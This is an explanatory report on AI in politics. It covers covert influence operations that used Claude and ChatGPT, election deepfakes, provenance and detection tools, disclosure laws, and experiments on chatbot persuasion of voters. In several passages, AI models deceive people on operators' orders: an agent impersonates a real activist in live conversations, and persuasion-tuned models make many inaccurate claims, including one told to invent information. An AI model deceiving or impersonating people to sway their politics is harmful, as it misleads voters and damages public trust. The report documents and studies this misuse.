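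In ISD's tests, Claude was the only chatbot that consistently calmed conversations. It recognised where they were heading and suggested that the user talk to someone they trusted. Dukić and colleagues think chatbots could support prevention work alongside human practitioners, with independent evaluation. Their results can't show whether this would work, because the analysts didn't hold extremist beliefs. A trial would have to recruit people who do and follow them long enough to see whether any change in their beliefs lasts.

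## Covert influence operations and how many people they reach

An influence operation tries to sway opinion while deceiving people or concealing who is behind it. Islamic State propaganda, by contrast, usually carries the group's name. In an influence operation, one person might write for a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and have them all praise the same minister in the same week. Governments and political consultants ran such operations long before language models existed. AI has made the writing much cheaper, but it is less clear that this brings a larger audience.

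### The parts of an operation

An operation starts with a client, such as a government or party that wants to change public opinion. Someone plans the campaign and chooses its targets, and someone writes the material. Fake news sites and personas (invented people with names, photographs and biographies) make the material look independent. The material then has to reach an audience through some form of distribution, such as an account with many followers, paid advertising, a radio station or a newspaper willing to print it.

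Influence operations now use AI for much of their writing. Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh used a program to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 picture descriptions from Claude, for videos aimed at rural viewers. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. A Kenyan operator decided what political posts should argue, then requested them 50 at a time.

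Operators also use AI for some of their planning and administration. People working for three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and databases of targets, work that would otherwise have required a staffed office. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking organiser used Claude to draft radio station employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, and to help decide which employees to dismiss.

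Fake outlets and personas depend on AI less than one might expect. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" whose website listed famous scholars. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Users in Russia had used ChatGPT only to write posts promoting the site. The institute has disputed press coverage of the findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to several people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

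Distribution is the part of influence operations that AI has changed least. When OpenAI published its first report on these operations in 2024, Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for the company, said in a story carried by LAist that AI had increased the volume of material and improved translations, but that operators still struggled to get it in front of people in a credible way.

### Influence for hire

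Clients can buy influence operations from commercial firms. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed at readers on six continents. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and gave real journalists' stories a political slant. Sometimes it slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. This is good reason to think that paying customers chose the message, because a propagandist with a cause would be unlikely to argue both sides. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were. It found signs that one or more of them had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, but no evidence that a government directed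 the work.

According to Anthropic, a technology company in Istanbul sold a more ambitious platform, built with Claude, that used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site. Its operators also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. They sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

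A client that hires a firm needs no expertise of its own and can more easily deny involvement, but it may not be able to tell what it has bought. The Malaysian platform let its user choose how many artificial views to add to a target's posts, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic does not report whether the prime minister knew about the request. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official, which might impress a customer even if few real people had seen the posts.

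Other firms run influence operations alongside ordinary marketing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Stop News", a Russian operation that also produced advertisements for companies, including unlicensed gambling businesses. In a later case, a ChatGPT user drew up a list of services on behalf of Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, and edited proposals for campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious proposal had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the work on the ground.

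### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, to compare how far operations spread beyond their own accounts. "Breakout" means that people outside the operation have picked up its material. The scale has six categories:

| Category | What investigators have to find |
|---|---|
| One | Activity on one platform, with no breakout |
| Two | Activity on several platforms with no breakout, or on one platform with breakout |
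| Three | Activity on several platforms, with breakout to real communities |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the material |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or spread it |
| Six | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations in its September 2026 report:

| Operation | Main route to the public | Category |
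|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| About 70 fake news sites for hire | Their own pages and fake accounts on X | Two |
| Commercial platform for Malaysian politics | Fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement | The movement's own broadcasters and social media | Two |
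| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on three platforms | Three |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Iranian messaging services and social media | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
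| News desks serving Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not rated |

The French agency's network produced a huge amount of text but stayed in Category Two because Anthropic found no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The radio operation had only one station but reached Category Four. The station's material also appeared on Telegram and in local news outlets.

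The Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded that station in 2017, according to an investigation by the All Eyes on Wagner project. The station therefore had a transmitter, and presumably regular listeners, years before anyone there used Claude.

The nine influence operations that Anthropic described reached the most real people through established state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, and spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. An employee of another state outlet used Claude to prepare captions and scripts for television. But one of the Telegram posts that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views, and the company could not tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

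Assigning the categories takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The exiled Iranian movement had satellite television and radio, but Anthropic put its campaign in Category Two, perhaps because no independent outlet carried the material.

A higher category also doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put the operation linked to the Rybar network, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category Three. It put another operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles, although its Facebook pages typically had only a few hundred followers. The scale is based on what kind of barrier an operation has crossed, so measuring its audience requires separate evidence.

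### Articles in real publications

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers that Argentine case, in which operators in several countries defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. It also describes an operation, probably Russian, that placed articles in African news outlets under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that the man exists. The operation had little success on social media, where its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it.

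In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an Iranian operation had used seven fake journalists to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen publications carried or republished nearly 100 of the articles, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One publication had almost two million followers on Facebook, though the number who saw any particular article was probably far lower. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes, views or replies and apparently reached far fewer people than the articles did.

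According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), one of the fake authors posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without prior review by staff. Middle East Monitor, a British publication, carried at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. This is the best argument in any of these cases that AI increased reach, because poor English used to be an obstacle to publication. But it is still an expert's estimate, and nobody knows how many articles the operators would have placed with a human translator.

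### The widest-reaching operation

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time reached further. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company rated the two campaigns Four and Five. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the Russian campaign received the Five and was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

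The rating is based on events that began in Peru, where the operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who said they supported Bandera from entering Poland.

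AI seems to have contributed little to the most far-reaching influence operation OpenAI has found. OpenAI found that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases it did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The operators relied mostly on older methods. They approached the Peruvian schools through a fake email address and ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did genuine research without knowing that they worked for Russians. OpenAI observed that the Russian and Iranian campaigns closely resembled those from before the AI age.

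The Russian operators did have ChatGPT write some audio scripts and forge documents that they could pass off as leaks, and part of this material turned up online. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. A denial is good evidence that a claim has reached officials, and it may bring the claim to people who had never heard it, but it doesn't show how many people believed it. The operators' own reports are even weaker evidence, because the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

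### Why output grows faster than reach

A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model generated the posts from the same prompt, differences in quality are unlikely to explain much of the more than 2,600-fold gap in views. Six posts are a small sample, but the size of the existing audience is by far the most plausible explanation.

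AI can increase an influence operation's reach by making writing cheaper, but the gain depends on how the operators spend the savings. Suppose an operation spends $50,000 a year on writers and $50,000 on advertisements, which reach a million people at five cents each. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $5,000 and the operators spend the savings on more advertisements, they reach 1.9 million people. If they spend the savings on writing instead, they get ten times as many articles but still reach a million people.

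Many influence operators seem to focus on posting in large volumes. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or about 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Such operators may be working to a quota, since officials can count posts more easily than they can measure changes in opinion.

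Social media companies also keep removing operators' accounts, so operators lose the audiences they build. The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the unit apparently went ahead without it, but platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Its surviving YouTube videos had no more than four views each. Operators who start again with new accounts have few followers, even if their chatbot writes well.

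A campaign meant to frighten one person can do harm without a large audience, and the Breakout Scale was not built to measure it. The Chinese user also described harassing dissidents abroad, including with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and claimed that some targets had become less active or given up. OpenAI could not verify all of this.

### Agents that run many personas

AI agents could make an influence operation's reach depend less on the followers it already has. A fake account that only posts slogans gives strangers little reason to follow it. An agent could take part in a community for months, remember what people told it and answer each of them individually. Human operators can manage this for only a few personas.

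Members of the campaign linked to the exiled Iranian movement shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files and could produce material without a person directing each session. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The fake accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once, a tiny audience, but one that thought the message came from someone they knew.

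If an agent ran 1,000 personas and each kept up conversations with 20 real people, it would reach 20,000 people. That is far fewer than a national broadcaster reaches in a minute, but it could be a large share of a small constituency or an exile community. Those people would also be getting personal attention instead of a post they might scroll past.

None of the operations Anthropic or OpenAI has described shows agents doing this successfully on a large scale. Real people would have to want the conversations, and personas with the same controller may share traces that reveal it. Anthropic connected the French agency's roughly 70 sites to a single operator because they ran on the same infrastructure. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns. In DiResta (2026), *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, she treats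 their influence on public opinion as an open question. Their effect on votes is even harder to measure.

### Do companies underestimate reach?

Anthropic acknowledges that its visibility ends once an operation is live. To trace material afterwards, investigators search for published text that matches what the model wrote. They can easily miss text that someone has translated, reworded, read aloud or posted in a private messaging group. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found matching videos but could not identify all the channels that published the output.

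Deleted posts also leave gaps in the evidence. OpenAI thinks its evidence about the campaign against Takaichi was probably incomplete because platforms had already removed so many accounts. The most skilful operators may never appear in a company's report. A company that bans an account early might also be biased towards believing that it prevented harm.

On the other hand, much of the evidence of failure does not depend on what AI companies can see. YouTube view counts, for example, are public. The Chinese unit's figures came from an insider with a strong incentive to make the campaign look successful, and they still showed that almost nobody responded. Stop News had 172 followers on its main X account, and no post there had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely.

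Corrections can also lower an estimate. OpenAI first rated Stop News Category Three, partly because several British websites appeared to be its partners. Later research by the French government agency VIGINUM and others indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

The case that these operations failed is therefore strong for fake accounts that post in public, which most of them relied on. It is much weaker for radio, private messages and articles in real publications, where outsiders rarely know how many people listened or read. Platforms and publishers hold some of the missing figures. If AI companies gave them the text each operation produced, they could count how often it appeared and how many real users saw it, including in posts they had since removed.

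## Deepfakes and AI-made advertising in elections

A deepfake is synthetic audio, images or video of a real person saying or doing something they did not. It misleads people about what that person said or did, whereas a covert network misleads them about who is speaking. Campaigns also use deepfake tools to make advertisements under their own names, and some of those advertisements are not misleading.

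### Four things people call deepfakes

A forger can make a candidate appear to say something they never said, and voters may hold it against the candidate. A forger can also deceive people about how or when to vote. This can work without changing anyone's opinion, by keeping one side's supporters at home.

Some AI-made election advertising is openly synthetic. NPR (2024) reports that before Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party had an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorse its candidates. Viewers knew he was dead, so they could tell the endorsement wasn't real. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* describes a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. About half of the 78 cases in that review involved no intent to deceive.

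The last of the four needs no AI. A politician caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was made with AI, although thousands of people had been there.

Some cases are hard to classify. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, spoke a sentence that the real Schumer had given to a news outlet. The footage and the tone of voice were fabricated.

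### Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both denied that the conversation had happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last two days before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer, 18% to 23%.

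The evidence that a deepfake swung this election is weak, although commentators often describe it as the first such case. Smer had led most polls for months. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who examined the case in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024, thought the attention paid to the recording had obscured wider causes, including low public trust and politicians who spread disinformation themselves.

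In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The call urged Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer admitted he was behind the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

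The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, not for cloning the voice. It also ruled that existing limits on automated calls cover AI voices. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* lists this ruling among several safeguards. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His defence had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot. Biden won easily on write-in votes, and nobody knows how many people the call kept from voting.

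### The fake withdrawal in Ireland

In October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video that looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. According to the Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), an AI version of a real newsreader announced that Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn. An AI Connolly confirmed it in front of a fake crowd. Then an AI political correspondent said that Friday's election was cancelled and that her rival would become president automatically. The video gave Connolly's supporters a false reason not to vote.

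The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it. Art O'Leary, head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video within minutes and that the system had worked with Meta, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Both accounts can be true, since spotting a fake is much quicker than getting it removed, but 12 hours is a long time so close to polling day.

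The video almost certainly didn't change the winner. A poll the week before had put Connolly on 38% and her nearest rival on 20%, and she won a majority of first-preference votes, according to the report by ODIHR's team of international election experts, *Ireland Presidential Election 24 October 2025* (2026). Even if every view on that account came from a different Irish voter, the video reached less than 1% of the 3.6 million people registered, though copies on other platforms would add to this. The same video could have affected the result of a race decided by a few thousand votes.

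Platforms did worse with less famous posts. Under a voluntary European scheme, approved researchers can flag election content for priority review. FuJo's *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted* (2026) summarises how platforms responded to the posts flagged in this election. Platforms acted on half of the AI-made items but on only 13 of the 85 items flagged as electoral disinformation. Researchers flagged only items they thought worth reporting, so the rates don't describe all false posts.

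### The 2026 US midterms

American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-made advertisements in 2024. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted them repeatedly during the 2026 campaign:

| Count | AI-made advertisements found | Spending on showing them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million |

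Political campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026, crediting the journalism institute Poynter). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the advertisements. Republicans told reporters that AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones (Axios, *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, also thinks that Republican voters mind them less.

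The $187 million covers every advertisement in which AI supplied any part, whether or not the advertisement was deceptive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, gives the example of a handshake that replaced stock footage. AI-made advertisements were also a small part of campaign advertising. According to *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), total advertising in congressional and governors' races was just under $2 billion when the project found its first $20 million of AI-made advertisements, so they made up roughly 1%.

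More than 70% of the 220 videos in Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) carried no notice that they used AI. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found the videos by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for synthetic-looking images. This method should find most advertisements that disclose their use of AI, but it will miss many that use it subtly and don't disclose it.

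The Texas Senate race produced some of the most deceptive examples. An advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democrat, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. A conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more AI videos mocking Talarico. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes them as lifelike scenes of events that never took place. Even viewers who recognised the videos as mockery could have come away with a false idea of Talarico's views.

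Talarico won, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a report for NPR, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. Republicans lost races up and down the ballot. These results show that AI-made advertisements don't guarantee victory, but they don't measure the advertisements' effect, because a candidate who won by three points might have won by four if the advertisements hadn't run.

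Comparing races wouldn't settle the matter either, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close result. Researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see an advertisement, preferably with chance deciding who saw it. They would also need to compare the advertisement with a conventional attack advertisement, since the campaign would probably have run one instead. Ridout mentions harms that vote totals would not show. Candidates lose time denying things they never said, and some voters may give up on working out what is true.

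### Dismissing real recordings

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake, not that fakes will dupe people. Researchers call the benefit to a politician who does this the "liar's dividend".

The best experiments on whether politicians gain by calling real scandals fake are only partly reassuring. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals, then showed some of them a false claim by the politician involved that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen a video of it. However, the experiments predate convincing AI video, and people who have since seen hundreds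 of realistic fakes may be more willing to believe that a real video is fake.

### Provenance records, watermarks and detectors

A provenance record is information about a file's origin that is attached to the file. The main standard is C2PA, which companies market as Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that supports it computes a short code from the file's contents, adds details such as which tool made the file and how someone edited it, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the contents, the code no longer matches them.

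Many cameras and AI tools don't create provenance records, and platforms often discard them when they process an upload, so a missing record doesn't prove that a file is fake. A valid record shows only where a file came from. A genuine video of a riot in another country can keep its record when someone reposts it with a false caption. Provenance records are probably most useful to honest sources, such as a news agency that wants to prove its recording of a politician is real.

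A watermark is a hidden pattern of changes that the AI generator makes to the picture or sound itself, each too small for people to notice. A program given the pattern then checks whether the changes match it more often than chance would explain. Google's SynthID works roughly like this. A watermark can survive copying and compression that would destroy a provenance record, although heavy alteration can weaken it. But the generator has to add the watermark, and nobody can force everyone who runs an open-weight model to do so. A company's checking program also usually recognises only that company's own watermark.

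Deepfake detectors are AI models trained on real and synthetic examples to estimate which kind a new file is. They don't need the cooperation of the generator's developer, but they tend to do worse on files from generators that did not exist when they were trained. Even a detector that seems accurate can mislead if fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 election videos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the real videos. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 real videos, so only about 15% of the videos it flagged would be fake. Each false alarm would also help a politician who wanted to deny that the recording was real.

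Journalists therefore combine detectors with other evidence. When The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an advertisement showing the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt in a polling place, it cited blurred signs, an oddly folded flag and unnatural movements as well as results from detection tools. These visual clues will become less useful as generators improve.

To label AI-made media, platforms rely on one of these methods or on the uploader's honesty. In the Irish election, researchers found 43 posts with AI-made media, and only 14% carried an AI label, according to RTÉ's *Investigation finds 172 false claim instances during Presidential Election*.

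### What labels do to belief

AI labels make people somewhat less likely to believe content, even when it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". People seem to treat the AI label as a mild warning, which is unfair to a campaign that used AI only to draw a background.

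Knowing that a video is fake doesn't fully undo its influence. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists who study misinformation, showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. A disclaimer on an attack advertisement may therefore satisfy the law without preventing harm to the person targeted.

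AI labels can also lower people's opinion of the candidate who used AI, as Scott Brennen and colleagues found in an experiment on political advertisements. Brennen explains in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the effect was small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. It appeared only for candidates from the viewer's own party or with no party. Even a small effect gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their use of AI voluntarily.

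### Disclosure rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a form software can detect. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is AI-made. Satire and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but companies with generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Separate EU rules, in force since 10 October 2025, require paid political advertisements to identify the sponsor and the election they concern.

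Neither set of rules would have done much about the Irish video. The AI Act's duties did not apply yet, the fake bulletin was apparently an ordinary post rather than a paid advertisement, and an anonymous forger is unlikely to obey a disclosure rule. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, but the European Commission judges whether their overall efforts are adequate, which takes much longer than a campaign. Ireland's own provisions on online political advertising and disinformation had still not taken effect when ODIHR reported in July 2026.

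### American laws and the free-speech objection

No US federal law requires political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), a Senate bill from July, would clarify that an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another campaign covers AI-made content. The bill would probably not apply to an attack advertisement like Paxton's, whose sponsor was publicly known.

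States have gone further, and by June 2026 at least 29 of them restricted AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. These laws typically ban deceptive deepfakes shortly before an election or require a disclaimer, but the details vary a lot. FiftyPlusOne explains that in California, Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt may not have needed to label AI videos if they were not intended to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

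California's broader laws failed in court. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her. The state then passed one law that allowed lawsuits over deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls and others sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both laws. He found that the platform law conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and that the law allowing lawsuits violated the First Amendment. The latter exempted parody only if it carried a label, and the required lettering was so large that it would have filled Kohls's whole screen. Early in 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down a similar ban there.

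Critics of these laws argue that political speech needs the strongest protection, and that the Constitution protects many false statements. Exaggeration and ridicule are normal in campaigns. An official or judge who has to decide whether a video is deceptive may be harsher on the other party's jokes, and people who fear a lawsuit may stop joking. These critics think candidates should respond to a false video by pointing out that it is false.

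Supporters reply that this remedy takes time, and neither Šimečka nor Connolly had much. A realistic forgery also differs from a cartoon or a false slogan because it seems to be direct evidence of what someone said. These are good arguments for acting quickly against forgeries in the last days of a campaign, but they don't justify California's treatment of parody.

The case for regulation is strongest for lies about voting itself. Officials can check whether an election has been cancelled without judging anyone's politics, and the Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to such lies would cover a bulletin like the Irish one but not Kohls's parody. It would not have helped Talarico. Kramer's acquittal also shows that juries may not convict even when the defendant has confessed to making the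 call.

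## Whether AI persuasion changes votes

Unlike an advertisement or a fake news article, a chatbot can ask a voter why they hold an opinion and answer their objections one by one. In experiments, such conversations change political opinions more than campaign advertising usually does. No published study has shown that these conversations have changed the result of an election. Much of the disagreement over whether they could is about how many voters would talk politics with a chatbot set up to persuade them.

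### Arguing about policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes the largest experiments on the subject. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with language models about issues from a list of 707. The researchers used 19 models and instructed them to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

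The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Talking with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how researchers set up the conversation.

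Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the models more persuasive. Another AI model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It judged 81% of them more accurate than inaccurate, but most of the changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy:

| Change | Added persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points | For the newer GPT-4o, accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% |
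| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Replacing GPT-4o's August 2024 version with that of March 2025 | 3.5 points | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points | Accuracy rose, if later training stayed the same |

Personal tailoring added only 0.4 points. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others were also trained on details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. This is fairly good evidence against the common fear that AI will sway elections mainly by tailoring messages to individual voters. Training is a more realistic concern. Picking the best of several replies made a small open-weight model, one that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the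 older GPT-4o.

The researchers estimate a shift of 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of methods, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Using these methods, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation instead of the usual six, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

### Does lying help?

The inaccuracies seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

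*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that compared newer models with human persuaders, supports this explanation. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

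Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up. So lying doesn't help a persuader much, but being careless about the truth barely makes them less persuasive. Because voters can't be relied on to notice false claims, accuracy depends largely on whoever builds or instructs the chatbot.

### Arguing about candidates

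People often have stronger opinions about presidential candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade voters about candidates in three national elections. The chatbot supported one of two candidates, chosen at random. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

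The table shows the gap between the two groups after the conversation. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were allowed to use facts and tailor their arguments.

| Election | Participants in the whole experiment | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in the share intending to vote for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
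| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap adds one group's shift towards a candidate to the other group's shift towards the rival, so the effect of a single conversation was typically smaller than the gap. In the United States, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and talking to the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4.

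David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), an independent commentary, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

The chatbots' use of facts mattered here too. When the researchers told them to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland. Removing personal tailoring in Poland made no significant difference.

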